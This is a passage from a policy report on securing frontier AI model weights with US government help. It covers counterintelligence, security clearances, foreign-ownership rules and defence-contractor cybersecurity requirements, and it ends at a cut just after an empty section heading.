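A private background check can cover a candidate's court records, former employers and debts. A government can also search immigration files, reports from allied countries and its own intelligence on foreign agents. Developers need the state to check candidates against those records, but an intelligence agency doesn't have to run the checks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, is a civilian body and already requires screening for people who work at nuclear plants.

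Government vetting often fails to catch people who later betray secrets. The Hacker News reported that a court sentenced a former NSA employee in 2024 to 22 years in prison for trying to sell secrets to Russia. Deeper checks should still make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to place someone inside a developer, but the developer would need its two-person rules and outbound data limits as much as before.

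Government investigation is harder to replace. A company can examine its logs, search its laptops and question its staff, but it can't tap an employee's home phone or follow a foreign intelligence officer to a meeting. The FBI can do both with the right legal authority, and it can connect a suspicious employee at one developer with a similar case at another. The developer mostly contributes evidence and doesn't need to give the FBI a model.

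### Testing by people who attack for a living

Commercial testers can break into a developer's network, try to talk their way past reception and send convincing fake emails. NSA and Cyber Command testers could also exploit flaws that the software's makers don't know about, and use techniques that nobody outside an intelligence service has seen. Their advantage in finding unknown flaws may be shrinking, since OpenAI's models can already find and exploit some of them. Techniques that combine hacking with human agents and altered equipment are still much harder to buy.

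The Pentagon's testing office has years of experience with attacks on the military's own systems, and its testers return after repairs to see whether the same attack still works. DOT&E (2019) found that critical missions remained at high risk of disruption and that defenders very rarely detected an intrusion quickly and responded effectively. The office had reported much the same problems in earlier years, so although such tests are good at exposing weaknesses, that evidently wasn't enough to get them fixed.

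Demand for the tests was also growing faster than the supply of qualified teams. An AI developer would compete for those teams with the military, which has the stronger claim on them.

An agency's need for secrecy can also limit what a developer learns from a test. Suppose NSA testers get into a weight enclave through an unknown flaw in a widely used program. If they explain how, the developer will fix the flaw and perhaps tell the program's maker, and the NSA will lose a way into foreign networks. If they don't explain, the developer learns only that its defenses failed. Before the test, the developer should settle what the agency will disclose, because a result it can't act on is of little use, and the agency will have learned exactly how to steal the weights.

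### Stray signals and altered hardware

An intelligence agency knows better than the contractors who build shielded rooms how far away a skilled spy can pick up a machine's signals and which changes to a chip are hardest to detect. It can therefore tell a developer where the public rules are too weak or needlessly strict.

The US government also has tamper-resistant technology that it has not shared with ordinary companies. It could license this to chip makers and let a civilian agency such as CAISI run the laboratories that test the resulting chips. There is no public count of the thefts such measures have prevented, so estimates of their value rely largely on the judgement of people who have carried out or studied such attacks. One advantage for developers is that an agency can explain how to build a room or a chip without seeing the model that will run there.

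### Arrest, sanctions and disruption

Only a government can imprison a thief or freeze a foreign company's assets. Arrest works best against insiders who stay in the country, and it usually comes after the loss. US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI secrets. But a former CIA officer told senators in April 2026 that the engineer had used the stolen technology to build a company, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*. Hackers at a spy agency in Beijing have little reason to fear an American court, but sanctions can reach the companies that would profit from their work. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called in November for penalizing those who extract American models' capabilities.

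Disruption means interfering with an attack at its source, for instance by disabling the servers that control it. Private companies can do part of this by closing accounts and servers on their own platforms. US law generally forbids them from breaking into anyone else's machines, so a developer needs Cyber Command or the FBI to go further. Even then, the effect may be temporary, because a well-funded attacker can rent new servers.

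Governments have their own reasons to provide these protections. Just Security argues that the case for acting against distillation rests on the US government's independent interest in keeping advanced capabilities away from the Chinese military and intelligence services. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights. A developer can point this out if an official presents an investigation or sanctions as a favour to be repaid.

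### A warning that came free

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused actors based mainly in China of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that the administration also planned to share intelligence with US companies and help them develop best practices.

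On September 8, the NSA, FBI and CISA jointly warned about distillation tactics they described as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). MeriTalk reported that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The warning listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

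Any developer could use these details to search its own logs without first getting security clearances for its staff, admitting inspectors or handing over a model. The agencies can therefore evidently give specific help against foreign extraction without conditions.

The largest developers may not have learned much from the warning, because some of the campaigns had become public in February and developers have records of what their own customers asked. The agencies could add a comparison across several developers, which no single company could make, and an official accusation that might support sanctions. Smaller developers and companies that resell access to models probably had more to learn. The warning also concerns distillation, which is easier to discuss in public than information from a secret source inside a spy service. An agency that learned of a planned theft of weights from such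 a source might insist on telling only people with clearances.

### Nevo's sprint to SL5

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the five security levels, makes the fullest public proposal for government help in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The paper calls for a two-to-three-year national effort coordinated by the National Security Council and the White House science office. The effort would aim to have the tools for SL5 ready in case AI becomes critical to national security, even if nobody deploys all of them immediately.

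| Part of the sprint | Main agencies | What they would do | What a developer might have to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | NSA, CISA, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA | Share ways to audit code; develop tools that rewrite insecure programs | Little, if it runs the tools itself |
| Hardware | Commerce Department, DARPA, National Science Foundation | Fund secure chips; release anti-tamper technology; trace supply chains | Disclosure of its suppliers |
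| Staff | CISA, DCSA, CAISI | Develop screening and access controls | Checks on employees and limits on their access |
| Facilities | Defense and Energy Departments | Build pilot sites, then full-scale secure data centres | Its weights on government property |
| Operations | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA | Attack important AI systems every quarter; report threats; speed up clearances | Realistic attacks and compulsory repairs |

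Nevo gives two reasons for not leaving the protection of model weights to the market. First, a developer suffers only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state plants a hidden weakness for use in a war, the developer's peacetime profits don't change. Second, competitive pressure discourages a developer from adopting SL5 alone.

The first argument is a good reason for the public to pay part of the cost, but it doesn't show that developers should give up control of their research in exchange. Much of the software and hardware work would produce tools that any company could adopt, as with published encryption standards, and the government could release these tools without negotiating with each developer.

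Nevo thinks a secure enough data centre is unlikely to exist without government support and would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the full-scale sites and run them with private partners, much as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories. The smaller pilot sites would run finished models rather than train new ones. They would also serve government customers and take in a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that it needed stronger protection.

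That arrangement would give the government far more power over a developer than a threat briefing would. As the building's owner, the government would decide who enters and could make it difficult for the developer to move its model elsewhere. Nevo leaves open whether the government would require companies to adopt the new protections, pay them to do so or let them choose. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard instead leaves most of the construction to the developer. A developer that can afford this construction would need the government only for testing and technical advice.

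### Whether the agencies can deliver

H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in President Trump's first term, told the House Intelligence Committee on July 21, 2026 that US counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". He said that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, counterterrorism drew resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American companies, Defense One reported. Seth Jones, a former official at US Special Operations Command, told the committee that many US states were also poorly equipped to counter Chinese spying, so state governments are unlikely to make up for weak federal counterintelligence.

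Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, was more hopeful about technology, saying that AI allows new kinds of analysis for detecting human spies. That may help a short-staffed agency, though someone still has to investigate the people the analysis flags.

The witnesses wanted more resources for counterintelligence and no longer ran the agencies they were criticising, so their testimony is weaker evidence than an audit would be. But the warning still matters to a developer that needs quick help. The NSA had its own difficulties in 2025, when it and Cyber Command went for months without a permanent leader, according to Defense One.

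The agencies have also failed to protect their own secrets. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA systems administrator, gave journalists details of the agency's surveillance programmes. *Officials Discuss Intelligence Programs at Senate Hearing* (Pellerin, 2013) describes two of them. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said there was "no doubt" that the United States would lose capabilities as a result of the leaks, according to DVIDS's *NSA Director*.

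Three years later, a person or group called the Shadow Brokers published attack code that allegedly came from an NSA-linked group. The code worked against firewalls and other network equipment from Cisco, Fortinet, Juniper and others, according to Hackett (2016) in *Data Sheet*. Many companies rely on that equipment to keep spies out. If the code came from the NSA, the agency had not disclosed flaws that left those companies exposed.

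In 2017, WikiLeaks published a collection of the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. A CIA programmer had taken them about a year earlier. The agency's review found that the CIA did not realise the tools were missing until WikiLeaks announced that it had them.

Staff records are also at risk. In *‘Not If, But When’*, Lyle reports an NSA official's account of intrusions at the Office of Personnel Management, which held background-check files on millions of people, and at two companies that ran such checks for the government. A foreign intelligence service can learn from these files who has debts, relatives abroad or something to hide. If a developer sends its engineers for government vetting, an attacker who steals the resulting files could use them to choose which engineers to approach.

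These leaks don't prove that agencies guard secrets worse than AI developers do. Intelligence agencies have many more employees and secrets, and have faced determined foreign spies for decades. Government leaks also tend to become well known, while a theft of weights may stay hidden. An agency can be very good at finding vulnerabilities in other networks and still leave some in its own.

The leaks are a good reason to limit what an agency takes away. If a developer gives the NSA a copy of its model and a full description of its defences, it creates another target for the same spies. The developer can avoid some of that risk by having testers work on its premises and leave their detailed findings there.

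## Clearing the company, its owners and its staff

Before a US official can show a developer a classified warning, the company normally needs a facility clearance, which allows it to see or hold classified information. Each person who reads the warning also needs a personnel clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) decides whether to grant both types of clearance for companies that work for the Pentagon and for many that work for other agencies.

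The rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They protect government secrets held by companies that do classified work, so a company's concessions under them are nearly always contractual.

### How a company gets a facility clearance

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires sponsorship by a federal agency or a contractor that already has a clearance, and the company must need classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement. The sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage. A developer's sponsor would therefore usually be a military or intelligence customer, or a cloud company that wants the developer's help on a classified project.

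The company must be organised under US law, operate from the United States or its territories and have a record of honest business. It must also appoint a senior manager who stays accountable for the site, a security officer, and an official who runs a programme to detect insider threats. One employee can hold more than one of these posts. Everyone who holds one needs a personnel clearance at the same level as the company's clearance and, with rare exceptions, must be a US citizen.

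DCSA then looks at everyone else who could influence the company's management or its classified work. It can require these people to get clearances or let the board formally exclude them from classified information. To exclude someone, the board must affirm that the person's position gives them no way to harm the classified work. The board can easily affirm this about an investor's representative who attends a few meetings a year, but would find it much harder with a foreign chief scientist who decides how the company trains the model the Pentagon is buying.

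The insider threat programme has to gather and connect signs that an employee may be leaking information or committing sabotage. The company must also report suspected espionage at any of its locations to the FBI. It must inspect its own security at least once a year, and DCSA sends inspectors as well. If federal investigators look into an employee, the company must give them personnel and security files and arrange private interviews during working hours.

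A developer that wants only threat briefings can seek a clearance without approval to store classified material, which DCSA decides separately. Its cleared staff could then read the briefings in a government building. A cleared company may not use its clearance in advertising. It can ask DCSA to end the clearance, but then has to return or dispose of any classified material.

A developer can also limit the burden by setting up a subsidiary for classified work, because DCSA considers parent and subsidiary separately. DCSA may still decide that the parent needs a clearance, which must then be at least as high as the subsidiary's. This could suit a developer that wants to sell to the military without opening its main research company to the government. But the subsidiary's clearance does not protect weights that stay with the parent.

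### Why guarding weights doesn't qualify

Weights that a developer trains with its own money for its own customers are commercial property, even if they could be dangerous in the wrong hands. A company can't get a facility clearance just because it has something valuable to protect.

A developer already cleared for other work, such as a small Pentagon contract, couldn't use that clearance to get government vetting for everyone who handles its weights. The rules let a cleared company request personnel clearances only for staff who need classified information to do their jobs. The company must keep the number to a minimum and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". The developer could also pass a DCSA review while its weights sat on a poorly defended commercial network, because those reviews concentrate on classified information.

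The government could remove the obstacle by bringing the weights under a classified contract. Everyone who handled them would then need a clearance, and the developer would lose much of its control over its own product.

A company can get the briefings more easily under a separate part of the rules, reproduced by FindLaw, which lets the Department of Homeland Security clear people in the private sector to receive classified information about cyber threats to critical infrastructure. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* recommends that the government formally designate leading AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would strengthen their claim to this kind of help. These clearances suit a handful of security staff who need to read warnings, but they aren't a way to vet a research department.

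Companies could get help with vetting their staff through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Issued in June, it gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting." The memorandum doesn't make this help conditional on a facility clearance, early access to models or a government contract.

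A developer that accepted the offer would give the government personal details about its staff, with their consent, in return for better checks. However, the agencies may not be able to provide all of these checks. Thiergart and colleagues think government involvement in private vetting might need new legislation.

### Foreign owners and the power they hold

DCSA also has to decide whether a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence. This applies when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting the company's management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. A foreign government's power can count even if the government has never used it.

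The company discloses its foreign ties on a form called the SF 328. If it answers yes to any question, DCSA considers how large the foreign stake is, who ultimately owns it and whether a foreign government is among the owners. It also considers whether that country spies on American targets, whether the company has broken export rules and how sensitive the classified information would be. The company must update the form when its circumstances change significantly. If it starts negotiating a sale or merger with a foreign buyer, it must tell DCSA and provide the relevant loan and shareholder agreements.

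Foreign influence can also come through loans, contracts and sales. DCSA may ask a company to change or end a contract, reduce its foreign income or separate the unit that does classified work. A developer that depends on a foreign government for data centres or revenue could therefore face questions even if it has no foreign shareholders.

The remedies for foreign shareholdings get stricter as the investor's power grows. The percentages below are examples from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, not fixed thresholds.

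| Remedy | When DCSA may use it | What the company must do | What the foreign investor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor can't appoint a director, as with a 10% holder who has no such right | Name the investor, certify that it can't reach classified information and renew the certificate every year | Its shares and votes |
| Security control agreement | The investor doesn't control the company but can appoint a director, as with a 25% holder who has that right | Add at least one outside director with a clearance and create a security committee of the board | Its votes and its seat on the board |
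| Special security agreement | The investor controls the company | Add three outside directors with clearances and create the same committee | A minority of board seats and a voice in the business |
| Proxy agreement | The investor controls the company | Put three independent US citizens with clearances on the board to cast the investor's votes | Approval of major steps such as a merger or a sale of the company's assets |
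| Voting trust | The investor controls the company | The same, with the three citizens also taking legal title to the shares | The same approvals |

Under a security control agreement or any stricter arrangement, the company gives up some freedom to manage its own security. Managers need approval from the chair of the board's security committee to appoint or replace the security officer. The company must also give DCSA a plan for keeping its communications separate from the investor's, including a detailed description of its network, and report on its compliance every year.

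A company under foreign control can get easier access to secrets if its owner gives up more influence. A special security agreement leaves the owner with a say in the business, but the government may have to make a special finding before the company can see the most sensitive material, including Top Secret information, intelligence from secret sources and details of secure communications. A developer would want these kinds of information from the NSA. A proxy agreement doesn't require the finding because the owner gives up nearly all its power.

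### Applying the test to sovereign funds

Several developers have raised money from foreign states and companies. Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's GIC among the investors in its September 2025 funding round. OpenAI's investors include SoftBank, a Japanese company, and MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi.

An investor in a funding round doesn't necessarily get a board seat. If a sovereign fund held a few per cent of a developer with no special rights, a board resolution would probably be enough. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, says a company may need a remedy when the stake reaches about 5%, and that rights such as a veto over board decisions can call for a stronger one. DCSA also treats government ownership as a factor in itself, so a sovereign fund might face more scrutiny than a foreign pension fund with the same holding.

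If a fund could appoint a director, the developer would move up to a security control agreement. Proxy boards are for companies under foreign control, and none of these four investors is known to control a leading developer. Gulf money would therefore probably not force a developer to hand its board to government-approved outsiders.

But these remedies keep an investor away from classified information, and weights usually aren't classified. Suppose a foreign fund owns 6% of a developer, has no board seat and is entitled to technical briefings on unreleased models. A board resolution could satisfy DCSA while the briefings continued. The developer could fix that without a facility clearance by amending the shareholder agreement to deny the fund access to weights, training code and security plans.

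Separately, a US government committee chaired by the Treasury reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses and some smaller foreign investments. It can do this whether or not the company wants a clearance, so any conditions it attached would be concessions imposed on the company.

### Clearing individual employees

As RAND explains, applicants for a personnel clearance must have duties that require classified information, and a government agency must sponsor the application. The applicant completes a long questionnaire, the SF-86, gives fingerprints and goes through an investigation, which for some agencies can include a polygraph test. Officials then decide whether the person is a security risk, using guidelines that cover matters such as foreign influence and financial trouble.

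The developer learns little from the clearance process. It may check that the employee's questionnaire is complete, but it may not use the answers for anything else or share them within the company. It is then told whether the employee has a clearance. If the government found a worrying debt that wasn't serious enough for a refusal, the developer might never know.

The checks continue after the decision. Under continuous vetting, automated searches flag new events such as an arrest, and DCSA considers whether they matter. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors have complained about a lack of data on how DCSA resolves these alerts, and that the agency is now gathering more.

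The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) also requires people with clearances to report foreign travel and foreign contacts, and the government analyses these reports for possible threats. AI researchers would find this more of a nuisance than most defence engineers do, because they attend conferences abroad, write papers with foreign colleagues and often have relatives in other countries.

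Past drug use is another obstacle. LawAI, a legal think tank, warns that the government's standards may disqualify or discourage experts, especially around Silicon Valley. LawAI was studying how the government could recruit AI specialists in an emergency, but developers' staff would face the same standards.

Non-citizens can't get an ordinary security clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) can give a non-citizen a "limited access authorization", but only if the person has rare skills that are urgently needed for a specific government contract and no suitable citizen is readily available. A senior official at the agency that wants the work must approve.

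Even then, the authorization doesn't cover Top Secret information, intelligence, secure communications or anything the government can't release to the person's home country. A foreign head of security at an AI company therefore couldn't read the NSA's intelligence about who is attacking the company.

### How long the wait is

Contractors waited an average of 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 days for a Secret clearance in the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). More recent figures from ClearanceJobs are higher.

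| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Officials may quote a developer much lower numbers. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) reported the fastest investigations in more than a decade, at 44 days for Secret and 57 for Top Secret. Those figures exclude the decision on whether to grant the clearance, which is now the longest stage.

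AI may speed up the investigations further. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that a DCSA official described using AI to make many small decisions and then bring the results to a human. But even if AI cut the Top Secret investigation to zero days, the other two stages would still take 146 days at their current pace.

Long-term comparisons of clearance times are unreliable because the government used to measure those times badly. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that much of the data published for 2020 to 2024 underestimated how long clearances took.

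Some applicants can start sooner on a temporary clearance, which normally lasts up to a year. DCSA may grant one if it has found nothing adverse so far, and may withdraw it later with no right of appeal. Non-citizens are not eligible.

### A private version of the clearance system

Thiergart and colleagues designed a substitute that a developer could run itself. Their draft SL5 standard sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Each higher level adds obligations to those of the level below it.

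| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background form, periodic criminal checks and account audits | A confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring and more frequent rescreening | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and referees | Giving notice of travel; two-person approval for critical operations |
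| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work in restricted compartments | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a background form modelled on the government's. The company checks the answers against sources that a private employer can lawfully use. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It also rescreens people when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring finds a problem.

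The gap between 18 and 13 months is small given how much more a custodian could steal. A foreign intelligence service that recruited a custodian the day after a screening would have more than a year before the next one. Until then, the company would have to rely on its monitoring and two-person rules.

The biggest weakness of private vetting is that a company can't search government and intelligence records. It can confirm that an applicant studied in Shanghai or worked for a particular start-up, but it can't find out whether an American agency has linked the applicant's former supervisor to a foreign spy service. Private vetting also does less to deter lying, because a lie on the government's SF-86 security questionnaire can be a federal crime, while an employee who lies on a private form mostly risks losing the job.

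State law limits even the checks a company could do. Most leading developers are based in California. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that an employer there must tell a candidate what an outside investigator will look into, get written permission and let the candidate request the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it concerns.

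Just Security suggests that the government do the sensitive part of the vetting and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would keep secret information out of the employee's file and close the largest gap in private vetting. It would also give officials an informal veto over a developer's hiring, since few companies would ignore a warning about someone who handles weights. A developer that accepts such help should ask for an appeal process and keep the final decision.

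One advantage of the private system is that it can include foreigners, although Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to screen them to an equivalent standard. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, apparently a later working version of the same rule, would let a developer either use the private levels or partner with the government and rely on official investigations. The task force thinks the partnership would give the strongest assurance.

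### What would happen to 400 staff

Suppose a developer has 400 employees with access to its weights. An agency agrees to sponsor all of them for Top Secret clearances and gives each a real need for classified information, which the present rules would rarely allow.

The number of ineligible staff depends on how many are not US citizens, which developers don't publish. The nearest figure is from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security. That group includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share of non-citizens among those researchers must have been lower. The table uses 70% as a ceiling and assumes two lower shares. It also assumes that the 243-day average leaves out the slowest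 tenth of cases, as ClearanceJobs' earlier figures did.

| Assumed share of non-citizens | Staff who can't get an ordinary clearance | Citizens who wait 243 days on average | Citizens who wait longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 288 | 32 |
| 35% | 140 | 234 | 26 |
| 70% | 280 | 108 | 12 |

In the middle case, the company would have to move 140 people away from the weights permanently. Another 260 would wait about eight months or more for clearances, unless they got temporary ones, and some might be refused. Few developers could accept that while racing to train the next model.

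If only 20 people could copy the weights and everyone else worked through software that prevents copying, the same 35% rate would make seven of the 20 ineligible for clearance. The other 13 would have to wait for theirs. The company could give the seven other work, or fill the 20 jobs with citizens from the start.

The number can't fall much further if the developer follows the SL5 draft, which requires two authorised people in the secure rooms at all times. Staffing one room this way takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine custodians per site working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. Twenty custodians could just about cover two sites.

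### Losing researchers or vetting only custodians

The best argument against wide clearance is that American AI depends on foreigners. Just Security cites research showing that 38% of authors at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. It also reports that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. China is trying to attract them through recruitment programmes. A researcher who can't work on the best models in California may well take years of experience to Beijing and work on slightly worse ones there.

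Nobody has measured how many researchers would leave, but the US government briefly put a broad exclusion in place. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. The government imposed this concession, and it was too short to show whether researchers would emigrate.

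Just Security proposes vetting employees according to their access. Most would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. Staff who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also face questions about their foreign contacts. Only the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would get something close to a full clearance investigation.

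This is the better policy, but it works only if the developer has few custodians, and the SL5 draft makes that difficult. The draft requires all equipment on the developer's isolated network, including researchers' terminals, to be in secure rooms. Anyone not at SenL-5 must be escorted in those rooms by someone who is. A developer that followed the draft literally would have to vet most of its researchers as if they were custodians or employ many escorts. Escorts also have to understand what they are watching, which has been a problem for cloud companies that use foreign engineers on government systems.

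The developer could avoid this by creating a lower level of access for rooms where nobody can reach the weights directly. That would put its research methods at more risk, as would vetting only custodians.

AI developers could use American export rules to manage the other researchers without clearing them. These rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Defence and chip companies have handled this for decades with written plans that set out who may see what, how the company screens them and which records it keeps. For certain transfers of military technology, companies can screen employees for substantial ties to particular countries instead of rejecting them for their nationality.

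An AI developer could adapt such a plan and log what its staff ask unreleased models, since a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Chinese researchers would remain the hardest cases, because the licence exceptions for nationals of partner countries don't cover them and the government's policy is to refuse licences that would give them military technical data. A developer would probably have to keep them out of some weapons-related tests, but they could continue with most other research.

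## Accepting inspections and reporting breaches: the rules for defence contractors

Facility clearances protect classified information, but defence contractors also hold a lot of unclassified material that a foreign military would like to steal, such as engineering drawings, test results and source code. The Pentagon protects this material mainly through a contract clause that requires contractors to meet a security standard, report breaches and hand over evidence afterwards.

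These concessions are contractual, and an AI developer that handles sensitive Pentagon information may have to accept the clause. Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for AI that cover model weights.

### What a contractor agrees to

The clause, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), is usually known by its number, DFARS 252.204-7012. It applies to unclassified computer systems that handle "covered defense information". The term means technical or other sensitive information that the government restricts and that either the Pentagon supplied or the contractor produced or used for the contract.

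Contractors have to protect those systems with the controls in the NIST SP 800-171 standard. The standard has 110 controls, according to Aprio's *What Are the Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2021). They cover ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication, encryption, activity logs and locked server rooms.

A contractor that discovers a cyber incident has further duties:

- report it to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovery
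- look for compromised computers, accounts and data, including on other parts of its network
- send any malicious software it isolates to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center
- keep images (complete copies) of the affected systems, and the relevant network traffic, for at least 90 days after the report
- give the Pentagon any further information or equipment that it needs for forensic analysis
- hand over the preserved evidence if the Pentagon decides to assess the damage

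A contractor may have to report an incident even if its harmful effect was only potential. It must also include the clause in its contracts with subcontractors that handle the same information. If the contractor stores that information with a cloud company, it must make sure the company meets a federal security standard and cooperates in the same way after a breach.

The clause doesn't require the Pentagon to repair the contractor's network or tell the contractor who attacked it. A developer that wants either should negotiate for it separately.

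### Three levels of certification

For years the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word that they had put the 110 controls in place. It created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether they had. Each contract sets the CMMC level a company needs, based on how sensitive the information is. The costs below are the Pentagon's 2024 estimates for companies that are not small businesses.

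| Level | What the company must have | Who assesses it | Official cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic controls | The company, every year | $4,042 a year |
| 2, self-assessed | The 110 controls | The company, every three years | $48,827 over three years |
| 2, certified | The same 110 controls | An accredited private firm, every three years | $117,768 over three years |
| 3 | The 110 controls and 24 stronger ones | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years, after a Level 2 certificate | $21.1 million to set up and $4.12 million a year to run, plus the assessment |

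At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. The cost estimates for Levels 1 and 2 leave out the controls themselves, because the Pentagon reasoned that contractors already had to have them. A company starting from nothing would therefore spend far more than these estimates.

A leading AI developer could easily pay any of these sums, but a small machine shop would find it much harder. The Pentagon expected a Level 2 certificate to cost a small company $104,670.

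The Pentagon planned to introduce the programme in four annual phases. The first began on November 10, 2025 and relies mainly on self-assessment. The second would have made outside certification a routine condition of contracts from November 10, 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it in July 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*). The suspension followed concerns about the burden on small contractors, according to Singsit (2026, *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*).

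A task force is reviewing the programme while self-assessments continue, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). The suspension also left the breach-reporting clause in force.

Only about 100 firms could carry out the outside assessments. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who said the Pentagon needed thousands. The Pentagon had estimated that more than 76,000 companies would need a certificate every three years, so each of the 100 firms would have to complete about 255 assessments a year, or roughly one every working day.

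Many contractors are still pursuing CMMC certification despite the pause in Phase 2. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports on an autumn survey by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments, in which most respondents already had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one. Companies that answer such a survey are probably keener on certification than those that don't.

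### What happens to a contractor that misstates its compliance

The main legal risk comes from the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes false statements to get paid can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who exposes the fraud can receive a share of the money, so a company's own security engineers may report it even if the Pentagon's inspectors miss it.

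MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million. Under the Pentagon's scoring system, a company with all 110 controls gets 110 points and one with none gets minus 203. MORSECORP had reported a score of 104. Its own consultant later put the score at minus 142, but the company took almost a year to correct the figure and did so only after receiving a subpoena.

More contractors could end up in that position. Two industry surveys published in August 2026 found that contractors' confidence in their compliance was rising faster than their ability to prove it (Kovacs, 2026, *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*). If an AI developer promises the Pentagon in a contract that its weights are at SL4 when its own security team knows they aren't, the promise could cost the developer more than the contract was worth.

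### Thefts under the rules

Contractors had until December 31, 2017 to put the NIST controls in place. In January and February 2018, Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a company that worked for the US Navy on undersea warfare, according to press reports that June. The data included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile to be launched from submarines. It was highly sensitive, but the company kept it on an unclassified network.

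The government didn't name the company or say whether it had complied, so the theft doesn't prove that the controls failed. Later cases are similar. In 2022, US agencies reported that several groups of hackers, probably including state-backed ones, had been active inside a defence company during the previous year. Some had kept their access for a long time.

Audits suggest that many contractors didn't follow the rules. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently using multifactor authentication, enforcing strong passwords or fixing known flaws, and that Pentagon contracting offices had not checked whether they were. The inspector general described many of the same weaknesses in a 2023 report.

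These failures are a good argument for outside assessment, since a company that assesses itself can overlook a missing control for years. But they also make it hard to judge how well the controls work. Nobody has published a comparison of thefts from contractors that fully complied and those that didn't.

Even full compliance probably wouldn't stop a determined state from getting the data. RAND asks for the same controls at SL3, which isn't meant to stop a leading intelligence service. CMMC Level 3 is meant to protect against more capable attackers, but its assessors visit only every three years and check for a known list of measures, rather than attacking the network with secret methods as an NSA team might.

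Certification is therefore mainly evidence that a developer took reasonable care, which has some value because customers, insurers and courts may ask whether it did. But certification is a poor reason to accept government inspection if the developer's aim is to keep out foreign spies.

### How far the rules reach AI developers

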